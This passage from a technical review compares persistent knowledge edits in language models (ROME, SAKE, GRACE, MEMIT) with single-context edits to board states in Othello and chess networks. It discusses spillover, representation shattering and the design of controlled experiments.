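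Editing at the final layer also helps SAKE keep the new answer when a user objects. On the first doubt test with GPT-2 XL, SAKE kept it in 98.7% of cases and ROME in 33.3%. The model has already processed the objection by the final layer, so nothing in the text can undo the change to the activation.

### The same edit at different layers

Cao and colleagues chose the layers for MEGA, which shares SAKE's detector, by examining about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE. They measured how much the output of each attention and MLP component raised the log-probability of the new answer, then compared the result with the unedited model.

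With all four methods, the new answer gained most of its support from attention in the middle and late layers. The pattern was broadly similar even though IKE changes only the prompt and ROME changes a matrix near the middle of the model. The later layers seem to carry a new fact to the answer in much the same way whether it comes from the weights or from the text. The evidence is observational and shows only that the overall patterns are similar, so the details could still differ.

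Cao and colleagues then moved MEGA's edit to different layers of GPT-2 XL, which they number from 0 to 47. The duration, the detector and the facts stayed the same. These are the results for the main version of MEGA, which edits the residual stream just after attention has added its output:

| Layers edited | New answer on edited prompt (%) | Rewordings (%) | Unrelated facts preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
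| 0–16 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 97.8 |
| 0–25 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 89.7 |
| 15–40 | 99.2 | 92.5 | 87.1 |
| 20–36 | 98.3 | 92.1 | 87.1 |
| 22–47 | 99.2 | 92.5 | 87.1 |
| 31–47 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 87.1 |
| 20 only | 2.5 | 3.3 | 99.9 |
| 30 only | 63.3 | 56.3 | 93.7 |

With persistence held fixed, success ranges from 1.7% to 100% depending on which layers are edited. But every layer range that works preserves exactly 87.1% of unrelated facts, probably because the detector wrongly admits about 13% of the unrelated prompts and any edit strong enough to work then changes their answers. Edits at early layers look safer only because they have almost no effect on any prompt.

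The Llama 2 results are even stronger evidence that the spillover depends on the detector, as Scialanga and colleagues had also argued about SAKE. Cao and colleagues tried eight combinations of layers and components on Llama 2. The share of preserved facts was 88.8% every time, while success on the edited prompt ranged from 0% to 99.2%.

SAKE succeeds at the final layer, whereas editing a board at the last layers failed because no later layers remained to work out the moves. SAKE doesn't need later layers because its map moves the activation directly towards one that produces the new answer. REMEDI is closer to a board edit, which changes something the network still has to calculate from. On CounterFact, REMEDI worked best at early layers, and Hernandez and colleagues used layer 1, which leaves nearly the whole model to respond to the changed name.

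### A stored list of activations

GRACE makes the trigger sharper. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, store the activation of each input that needs correcting as a key, together with a replacement value and a radius $\epsilon_i$. With $i$ as the key nearest to the incoming activation $h^{l-1}$, the edited layer gives

$$h^l = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_i) < \epsilon_i \\ f^l(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

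where $f^l$ is the original layer. Outside every radius, the model behaves exactly as before. If a new edit falls near a key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a second key and shrinks both radii to half the distance between them.

Hartvigsen and colleagues compared GRACE with ROME in GPT-2 XL on 1,392 sequential edits that replaced false sentences in biographies with correct ones. They first fine-tuned the model on biographies of this kind. The table gives perplexity on each kind of text after all the edits (lower is better).

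| Method | Ordinary web text | Corrected sentences | Sentences that were already accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.98 | 132.7 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,449.3 | 28.14 | 107.76 |
| ROME | 30.28 | 103.82 | 14.02 |
| GRACE with a soft trigger | 25.47 | 79.30 | 10.07 |
| GRACE | 15.84 | 7.14 | 10.00 |

All 1,392 GRACE edits were active while the model read the web text, and they caused no measurable harm. Persistence alone therefore doesn't necessarily hurt performance on unrelated text, even after many edits. ROME roughly doubled the perplexity and retained few of its corrections, but the task suited it poorly because ROME inserts a single object for a named subject, and these edits replaced whole sentences.

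The version with a soft trigger is a better comparison. Like GRACE, it stores activations and leaves the weights alone, but it blends the stored entries by similarity instead of applying one inside a fixed radius. Its results are closer to ROME's than to GRACE's. On a question-answering task with a smaller model, T5, the soft version scored 0.27 on its own edits and 0.25 on the model's original test, where 1 is perfect. GRACE scored 0.96 and 0.69, and the unedited model scored 0.72 on the original test. The two versions differ mainly in how they select an entry, so selection probably accounts for most of the gap.

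GRACE's success on corrected sentences partly follows from the test's design, much like REMEDI's 100.0 on neighbours. When an input that GRACE has stored is entered again, its distance from its own key is zero, so the edit applies unless a later edit has interfered. Rewordings are harder for GRACE. In the biography test, it needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits, so nearly every key covered only one sentence.

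Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits to T5 with different starting radii to test how well the edits carried over to rewordings. A larger radius extended the edits to more unseen rewordings but interfered more with unrelated inputs. Layers that place equivalent questions close together are also easier to edit this way.

No practical radius would extend an edit to its logical consequences, because a question about a consequence needs a different answer from the one the stored value produces. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, but the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

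## Persistent edits in small models trained on synthetic data

Nobody can list everything a language model has learned, so tests only sample the damage from an edit. A small network trained on synthetic data is easier to check, because the researchers wrote every fact and rule in the data. If permanent edits damage such a network too, the damage doesn't require natural language or a large model.

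### A ring of invented facts

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 numbered entities. They arranged the entities in three rings, each containing all the entities in an independent random order. Each fact states which entity lies one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of the rings. This gives 24 relations and about 49,000 facts, and the training text consists of chains of these facts.

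Before any edit, the network recalled 93.7% to 99.4% of the facts, depending on the ring. It did equally well on withheld facts that follow from others. For example, if entity 7 comes right after entity 3 clockwise, then 3 comes right after 7 anticlockwise. Plots of the activations also showed the entities arranged in a ring, so the network had learned more than a list of separate facts.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to edit the first-layer MLP so that one fact had a new answer, between one and four places along the ring from the old one. They also made corrections, which give the right answer to a fact the network had learned wrongly. The table gives the average percentage-point change in recall on a ring not involved in the edit, which would be zero for a perfect edit.

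| Method | Correction | Moved 1 place | Moved 2 places | Moved 3 places | Moved 4 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.83 | −1.75 | −67.00 | −76.12 | −77.90 |
| MEMIT | −6.54 | −1.19 | −51.85 | −63.96 | −70.26 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.75 | −0.92 | −47.53 | −59.57 | −66.09 |
| PMET | −2.01 | −0.98 | −43.40 | −44.29 | −52.67 |

Moving one answer by two places made the network forget roughly two thirds of an unrelated ring. A ROME edit did far less damage to GPT-2 XL, lowering its neighbourhood score by a net 2.7 points. The ring test is stricter, because the network must pick the right entity out of 2,048, but the small network clearly isn't easier to edit safely.

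Its size may be part of the reason. With $C$ as the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary tokens, ROME's trigger $g(k)$ typically gives such a token this share of the change (the root mean square):

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[g(k)^2\right]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}}$$

The quantity under the root on the right varies by subject, but its average over ordinary keys is exactly $n$, the number of entries in a key, so an ordinary token receives a share of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, which gives about 1.3%. The ring network's activations have only 24 entries. If its MLP expands them fourfold, as the nanoGPT code it builds on normally does, a key has 96 entries and the typical share is about 10%. This rough estimate agrees with Nishi and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the network stores its facts in compressed, overlapping form.

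ROME computes the trigger without using the new answer, so the trigger can't explain why the damage grows with distance. For a given subject, moving the answer one place or four places along the ring affects the same tokens in the same proportions, and only the vector changes. The next entity on the ring is probably close in the network's representation, so a small vector is enough to reach it, while a more distant entity needs a larger one, which is also partly applied to every other fact. The average loss rises from 1.75 to 77.90 points although the edits are equally persistent.

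Nishi and colleagues call the damage "representation shattering", meaning that the edit distorts the ring on which the network had placed its entities. They measure it as the change in distances between entities relative to the original distances. For ROME, this measure rose from 1.84 for moves of one place to 28.68 for moves of four. Among corrections, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

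The measure tracks loss less closely across methods. With moves of four places, MEMIT distorted the distances about a quarter as much as ROME (7.70), yet it caused 90% as much loss. The same oversized push could therefore produce both the distortion and the loss, and Nishi and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the distortion causes the loss. Damage also occurs when a new fact doesn't contradict the ring, since the network lost almost 22 points when ROME was used to correct an error.

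They also looked for the effect in pretrained models. In Llama 3, they used MEMIT to change the answers to 36 prompts of the form "January is followed eight months later by the month of", so that each answer came one, two or three months too early. The larger the shift, the more the edits distorted the ring in which Llama 3 represents the months, and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. They applied the edits cumulatively in nine batches of four, so the experiment doesn't show what a single edit would do.

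In a test closer to the synthetic experiment, Nishi and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed each of 25 European cities in another country. Moving a city to the country farthest away in the model's representation caused about 15% more distortion on average than moving it to the nearest one. The effect has the same direction as in the ring network but is much weaker.

These results show that the damage can occur without natural language, and they suggest that it doesn't require a large model. They also show that the harm from a persistent edit depends heavily on the method and on the size of the change. They don't separate the effect of persistence from that of the method, because all four methods leave their changes in the weights while other facts are tested, and Nishi and colleagues didn't run a version of the edit confined to chosen prompts.

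### Units that work as switches

If overlapping storage makes persistent edits spill over, a network with less overlap should be easier to edit. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) tested weight edits in networks designed to have readable units. Oskin trained them on web text, not synthetic data, but at 125 million weights they are small for language models.

An ordinary MLP neuron can take almost any value. Oskin's units instead combine two numbers between 0 and 1:

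$$A = \sigma(W_a x), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x), \qquad h = \left[\,A \odot B\,;\; A \odot (1-B)\,\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number into that range, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Half of the units are active when both $A$ and $B$ are high, and the other half when $A$ is high and $B$ is low. Training pushes $A$ and $B$ towards 0 or 1, with an extra term that stops each from taking the same value for every input.

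The edit adds $\beta e_T$, a multiple of a word's vector, to one unit's output weights. This makes the network more likely to produce the word whenever that unit is active. It is a persistent column edit, like those of Koltcov and colleagues. Oskin scaled the edits until they had equal effects where their units were active, then measured how much the predictions changed at all other positions.

Edits to units that were almost always close to fully on or fully off disturbed other positions about 370 times less than edits to units that usually took intermediate values. In the first three layers, edits to the readable units were 1.4 times as local as edits to ordinary neurons in a conventional network of the same size. The ratio was 184 in layers 7 to 9 and 52 in the last three layers.

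Part of this advantage comes from how it is measured. A unit whose output is zero adds nothing at that position, however large the edit to its output weights, so a unit that switches sharply on and off will score well at positions where it is off. The total change over all positions was similar in both networks (0.019 against 0.026), but the readable network concentrated it where the unit was active. A persistent edit still needs this concentration, and Oskin obtained it without shortening the edit's duration.

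Oskin then trained another version with a penalty on units that tend to be active together. Without the penalty, changing one concept required editing a median of 562 units, and the disturbance elsewhere grew with the strength of the edit. With the penalty, editing one unit was enough, and the disturbance was about a hundred times smaller at most strengths. The two versions predicted text about equally well. Oskin warns that units that share less may be worse at combining familiar concepts in new situations. Every result comes from a single training run.

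The same design allows a more selective trigger. Oskin rewrote one unit's input weights so that $A$ responded to "king" and $B$ to "France". The unit's output reached 0.35 when the text contained both and was exactly zero when it contained only one or neither. ROME's trigger can't do this because it only adds up evidence, so a strong match on one feature can make up for a missing match on the other. For a fact edit, such a unit might respond to the Space Needle only in questions about its location, provided it acted at a token late enough in the prompt to have information about both the subject and the question.

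None of Oskin's edits was a fact replacement tested on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, so there are no scores to compare with ROME's. Making a word more likely is also easier than changing what follows from a fact.

### A rule as the counterpart of a fact

The disc on E6 changes from game to game, so it is a poor analogue for the location of the Space Needle. A rule of the game is a better one, because it holds in every game and the network can have learned it only during training. The same is true of the starting position. As Li and colleagues describe, every Othello game begins with the same four discs in the centre of the board, and the list of moves never includes them.

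*MetaOthello* defines a game by its starting board, the rule for which moves are legal, and the rule for how a move changes the board. An experimenter could try to rewrite any of these in a trained network's weights. A simulator could then supply the correct moves under the new rule for every position, so the experimenter could count misses and spillover over entire games, which is impossible with edits to facts about the world.

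The three targets would also need different triggers. A new starting position should apply in every game, while a new rule about diagonal captures should matter only where a diagonal capture is possible. Comparing these two edits in the same network, with duration held fixed, would show how much of the difficulty comes from selecting the positions where an edit should apply.

Searches of arXiv found no weight edit that changes a rule or a starting position in a chess or Othello network, although such work may have been published elsewhere. Brodjian and colleagues changed Othello's rules by training a new network for each variant, so their work does not show whether an edit could turn one variant's network into another's.

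Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to deleting a rule, reported in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted small decision trees to predict each MLP neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons respond when a particular line of discs makes a particular square legal.

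Singh and colleagues tested this on each of the 60 squares where a player can move. For each square, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control. They then set the neurons that respond to the target pattern to zero and measured the probability of a move to that square in every position from 500 games where exactly one of the two patterns was present.

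| Effect on the square | Target pattern, all 60 squares | Control pattern, all 60 squares | Target pattern, 48 outer squares | Control pattern, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value (% of cases) | 28.7 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value (% of cases) | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.76 |

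The abstract reports an effect five to ten times stronger on the target patterns. Some of the stricter measures on the outer squares match this, but the average drop in probability is only about twice as large. In 71% of cases, the intervention still left the square with at least a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must also help to recognise the pattern.

Setting a neuron to zero at every token is equivalent to deleting its column from the MLP's second matrix. Deleting the columns would have applied the change to every game, but Singh and colleagues edited the activations instead and report results only for positions that contain exactly one of the two patterns. The control therefore works like a narrow neighbourhood test in which the square is the same but is legal for a different reason. The effect on play in all other positions is unknown.

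*MetaOthello* comes closest to switching a network from one rule to another. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained a network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a capture flips only the two outermost enclosed discs. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the network has to spread its predictions over both. The researchers found a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers that separates the games and added steering vectors to the activations there.

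The experiment measured the probability on moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Before steering, 48% of that probability was on moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering in the other lowered it to 1%. Steering a different attention head in the same layer, as a control, had no effect.

A second mixture paired ordinary Othello with a game that has a different starting board and different rules. Here steering worked in the second and third layers, but its effect shrank from about 75% of the possible improvement early in the game to about 30% by move 30.

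In both mixtures the network had already learned the two sets of rules during training, so steering only had to select one. ROME has to add an answer that isn't already the model's most likely output. An experimenter could make the switch permanent by storing fixed steering vectors in biases, but Chawla and colleagues steered only openings legal in both games. A test of persistence would also need games whose moves fit only one set of rules, to see whether the network still plays those correctly.

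## Separating persistence from the other differences

A board edit and a ROME edit differ in at least six ways besides how long they last. Some of these differences raise the board edit's score and others raise ROME's, so the gap between their published scores could overstate or understate the effect of persistence.

| Difference | Board edit in chess | Fact edit with ROME | Whose score it probably raises |
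|---|---|---|---|
| What the input contains | Moves that lead to the old board | Usually no mention of the old fact | ROME's |
| The change itself | Delete one piece | Replace one answer with another | The board edit's |
| What counts as success | A complete legal move | The new answer is more probable than the old one | ROME's, slightly |
| Data behind the edit | Probes trained on 10,000 games | One fact, plus statistics from Wikipedia | The board edit's |
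| Fitting to each case | One strength for all positions | A new vector for each fact | ROME's |
| Network | 25 or 50 million weights, with a known correct board | 1.5 billion weights or more, with a sample of facts | Unclear |

The contents of the input probably matter most. A chess position is a passing state, and a board edit has to override the moves in the input, which still describe the original position. The location of the Space Needle is a stored fact, and nothing in the prompt contradicts the edited answer. When users objected to the new answer in tests by Ma and colleagues, ROME's success fell from 99.9% to 16.9%. ROME might look much weaker if every prompt supported the old fact.

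The success measures differ less than they seem. Efficacy compares only two answers, but Meng and colleagues also tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE, where the new answer had to be the most probable. GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 22.2% to 99.8%. The zsRE facts are easier than CounterFact's false ones, but the result suggests that a lenient measure doesn't explain ROME's near-perfect efficacy. Answer length matters more, since ROME's success halved when Yang and colleagues let the model decide where to stop, whereas a chess move ends after a few characters.

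Karvonen trained probes on thousands of labelled positions, but they supply one fixed vector for each piece and square, whereas ROME fits a new vector to each fact, using the same prompt that the efficacy test scores. Karvonen also searched for a separate strength in each position, which reached about 98% legal moves. This search used the outcome to choose the setting, as ROME's does, so 98% is the better figure to compare with ROME's 100%. ROME still has more freedom, because it adjusts all 1,600 entries of a vector in GPT-2 XL instead of a single strength.

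Deleting a piece may also be easier than replacing one. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues report 0.02 errors after erasing a disc and 0.10 after flipping one. Karvonen reports no test that changes one chess piece into another.

The effect of the network is harder to predict. Exact ground truth helps an experimenter train probes, but it also exposes every illegal move, whereas CounterFact samples only a few prompts per fact. Small networks may be more fragile, as the ring experiments suggest, but a chess network also uses all of its weights for one game.

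Persistence can't explain a lower score on the edited prompt, because both kinds of edit are active there. The effect of the other differences on that score is easier to see in experiments where researchers edited a language model's temporary state instead of a stored fact.

### Emptying a beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, ran an experiment that resembles a board edit. They used BART and T5, two language models in which an encoder turns the whole input into vectors and a decoder reads these vectors while it writes. They trained both models further on texts that list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The models had to write the next instruction.

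The researchers prepared two texts with the same list of beakers. One text ends by draining the first beaker, and the other by draining the second. In these encoders, unlike in GPT models, later words can affect the vectors for earlier ones, so the vectors for "the second beaker has 2 red" can differ between the two texts even though the words are the same. They encoded the first text and replaced the vectors that describe the second beaker with those from the second text. If the models use these vectors to keep track of the beakers, they should now treat both as empty, although only one is drained in each text.

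The table shows how many of the generated instructions would be possible with one or both beakers empty.

| Model and encoding | Both empty (%) | First empty (%) | Second empty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, first text unedited | 20.4 | 96.2 | 21.6 |
| BART, edited | 57.7 | 86.7 | 64.8 |
| T5, first text unedited | 37.9 | 93.0 | 40.8 |
| T5, edited | 75.4 | 86.8 | 84.5 |

This is the closest natural-language match to Karvonen's legal-move rate, because both count generated continuations that are possible in the altered situation. The chess edit scores higher (92.0%, up from 40.5%), but the chess network also makes fewer mistakes without an edit, when 99.9% of its moves are legal on the real board. When the second beaker is drained in the text itself, only 87.2% of T5's instructions and 87.7% of BART's are consistent with that.

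One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the gap between the unedited score and the score in a real situation the edit closes. For the second beaker, it closes about 94% of the gap in T5 and 65% in BART, compared with about 87% in chess. The comparison is rough because errors about other pieces also lower the chess score, while the beaker figures ignore the first beaker. Still, the lower raw score in T5 mostly reflects ordinary errors, and the large difference between T5 and BART has nothing to do with persistence.

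The design also gave the language models an advantage. The edit comes after the encoder's last layer, so no later encoder layer can restore the old contents the way later layers do in Othello-GPT. The decoder then reads the same edited vectors for every word it writes, so one edit lasts for the whole instruction.

The edit had side effects within its own text. It was meant to change only the second beaker, but the share of instructions consistent with the first beaker being empty fell by 9.5 percentage points in BART and 6.2 in T5. A neighbourhood test on other texts would not have detected this.

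### Swapping which country belongs to whom

Suppose a text says that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand. A model reading it has to keep track of which country goes with which person, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the model must represent these pairs in its activations, because they come from the text and not from training.

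They propose that the model marks the name and the country of each pair with matching vectors. For country $a$ in pair $k$, the activation is roughly

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ marks the pair. If this is right, adding the difference between the two markers to one country, and subtracting it from the other, should swap the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference from 500 samples and tested the swap in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. The scores show how often the model still preferred the original answer, after a correction for its general preference among answers.

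| Edit | Question about the first person (%) | Question about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the countries' markers | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the names' markers | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97 to 98 | 100 |

The swap succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, on a measure much like efficacy because there are only two candidate answers. An edit confined to one context can therefore match ROME's near-perfect score on a similar measure. But the conditions were favourable, because Feng and Steinhardt edited the activations at every layer and froze those of the other names and countries, so the model couldn't rebuild the original pairs.

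Their experiments also bear on two other differences in the list, network size and amount of data. The edits worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families, so a large network isn't necessarily harder to edit. More data doesn't reliably mean a better edit either. Here 500 samples were enough, and the beaker edit copied vectors from another text, while Karvonen's probes needed 10,000 games for a rate of 92%.

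Longer lists are more complicated. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, using texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea". A model could answer "What does Tim love?" by looking up the fourth pair, by looking for the pair that contains "Tim", or by following a pointer directly to "tea". The researchers replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with one from a second prompt designed so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer.

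With 20 groups in the list, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The other two mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. An edit that changed only the position would therefore often fail in the middle of a long list, regardless of how long the edit lasted. The same could be true of a fact edit that changes only one of several routes to an answer.

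### Four cases in order

The difference between board edits and ROME is easier to analyse in steps. These go from a board edit in one context to a fact edit in one context, then to a persistent edit in activations, and finally to a persistent edit in weights. Each step should change mainly one thing.

| Step | What mainly changes | Is there a shared measure? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
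| Board edit to fact edit, both in one context | A passing state becomes a stored fact | No | Permitted continuations: 92.0% in chess, 75.4% in T5, 57.7% in BART, all for passing states |
| Fact edit in one context to persistent activation edit | A detector replaces the experimenter | Yes, for unrelated facts | SAKE preserves 83% to 84%, compared with 100% if switched by hand |
| Persistent activation edit to persistent weight edit | The place of the change | Yes | SAKE and ROME on the same facts: 83% and 86% preserved in GPT-2 XL, 84% and 91% in Llama 2 |

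The lack of a measure for the first step is a serious gap. The beaker and binding experiments used language rather than board games, but they still edited information supplied by the text. REMEDI edits stored facts within a single context, but its efficacy score isn't comparable with a legal-move rate.

The second step needs no new experiment. Cao and colleagues measured the share of unrelated answers that stay the same when the detector from *SAKE* determines where the edit applies. If a person switched the same edit on only for the intended prompts, all unrelated answers would stay the same by definition. Using the detector instead therefore lowers this share by 17 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 16 in Llama 2. ROME lowers it by 14 and 9 points, respectively.

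The third step is clearer in theory than in the measurements. ROME could run as an activation edit with the same outputs, so moving the edit from weights to activations, with nothing else changed, should not lower its scores. SAKE and ROME score differently because they also differ in their triggers, layers and training data.

On GPT-J, ROME's efficacy is 1.8 points higher than REMEDI's, and its neighbourhood score is 20.9 points lower (79.1 against 100.0). If the two neighbourhood scores use different scales, about 17 of the 20.9 points come from the unedited model's own mistakes, leaving about four that persistence could explain. Those four points are a net figure, so the number of answers that changed could be higher.

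### When the comparison is fair

If a researcher wants to know whether a chess network uses its internal board to choose moves, they can edit that board partway through the computation and check whether the moves change to match. An edit in a single context is enough for this test, and repeating the test in 5,000 positions makes a lucky result very unlikely. Leaving the edit in place for other games would add no evidence. For this purpose, ROME's neighbourhood score is irrelevant, and the step in ROME that should be compared with a board edit is substituting $v^*$, before any weights change.

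Such an edit still needs controls. Feng and Steinhardt's random vectors had no effect, and swapping both sets of markers restored the original answers, so the result can't come from general disruption. The choice of layer also matters. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, the answer to the second prompt was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the first. Replacing the activation just before the model retrieved its answer didn't make it output "cod", but replacing it one layer later did. The later activation already contained the answer, so inserting it is weak evidence of how the model finds an answer. SAKE edits the final layer, so its results have the same weakness.

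*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the beaker experiment as tentative evidence that a model represents the state of the things described in its input. It calls the representation approximate because some instructions still didn't fit after the edit. Making the edit permanent wouldn't have strengthened that evidence.

Meng and colleagues also say they built ROME to help explain how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. Testing a claim about storage does require changing weights. But a successful weight edit shows only that a matrix can hold the new fact, not that it held the old one. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

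An edit meant to correct a deployed model, by contrast, has to apply automatically, because someone who asks where the Space Needle is may not know that the model would get it wrong. Hernandez and colleagues describe this as a limitation of weight edits, since users can't choose when to apply them. REMEDI's perfect neighbourhood score shouldn't count in its favour here, because its edit does nothing unless someone already knows that it is needed. Hernandez and colleagues also acknowledge that users may not have the correct attribute to hand.

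The exception is a mistake about a single text, such as Anita's biography, where the correction should end with the text.

It is therefore reasonable to compare a board edit with ROME as evidence that a network uses a representation, as long as the scores come only from prompts where both edits are active. The two aren't alternatives for correcting models, because the board edit was never meant to last beyond the game.

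### Experiments that would settle the matter

The most direct test would use the same $v^*$ for each CounterFact fact in four ways:

| Condition | Who or what selects the prompts | Where the change is | Other edits in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Substitute $v^*$ at the subject's last token | The experimenter | Activations | None |
| 2. Add the change at every token, scaled by $g(k)$ | ROME's trigger | Activations | None |
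| 3. Write the change into the weights, then restore them | ROME's trigger | Weights | None |
| 4. Write the change into the weights and leave it | ROME's trigger | Weights | All earlier ones |

On neighbourhood prompts, the difference between conditions 1 and 2 measures the damage from leaving the edit active with an imperfect trigger. On rewordings, the same difference measures how much of the edit the trigger fails to apply. Conditions 2 and 3 should match apart from rounding, so comparing them is a useful check on the code. The difference between conditions 3 and 4 measures the damage from accumulated edits. ROME already computes $v^*$ for every edit, so the first two conditions need only a few extra forward passes per fact.

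A second experiment could use a question whose answer depends on both a passing state and a stored fact. Answering "Which city does Alice live in?" requires combining the information in the prompt that Alice lives in France with the fact, learned in training, that France's capital is Paris. An experimenter could swap the markers so that Alice goes with Thailand, or substitute a vector at "France" that makes its capital Bangkok. Both edits would last for one prompt and aim for the same answer, so a difference in success couldn't come from persistence or from the measure. A follow-up question about Alice's country would confirm that the edits had changed different things, since only the first should change that answer. The vector would have to be optimised on sentences of this form too, because one optimised only for "The capital of France is" might not work here.

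Board edits also need a test that lasts longer than one move. The experimenter could choose altered boards that a real game can reach, and continue each game for ten moves that are legal on both the old board and the new one. One version would reapply the edit at every move, with a vector chosen for the altered board at that point. Another would edit once and let later tokens read the stored activations. The experimenter could also run the unedited network on a real list of moves that leads to the same altered board, to measure how well it can do without an edit. If the version that reapplies the edit stayed near 0.1 errors per move, the main obstacle to a lasting board edit would be that the network recomputes the position.

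The experimenter could then give the board edit a trigger like ROME's:

$$x' = x + s\,\mathbf{a}\,(\mathbf{b}\cdot x)$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is the probe's direction for an opponent's disc on E6, $\mathbf{a}$ is the vector that turns that disc into the player's own, and $s$ is the strength of the edit. The edit would apply in every game without anyone choosing the position. A simulator could count how often the edit failed to flip an opponent's disc on E6 and how often it changed the predictions when the square held something else. Those counts would be the board-edit counterparts of the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores.

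Changing a rule of chess would come closest to editing a stored fact in a network with exact ground truth. Banning castling would be a poor choice, because game records use the letter O only for castling, so an edit could succeed just by suppressing that character. Banning the pawn's initial two-square advance would be better, since "e4" can also describe a one-square move from e3. The test games would have to reach their positions without any two-square advances, or the record would contradict the new rule.

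The experimenter would search for one change that enforces the ban, then apply it both by hand in chosen positions and permanently in the weights. They would measure success in positions where a two-square advance would otherwise be legal, and spillover in all other positions. Karvonen's unedited networks make legal moves 99.8% to 99.9% of the time in ordinary games, so even slight damage from a permanent edit would be visible.
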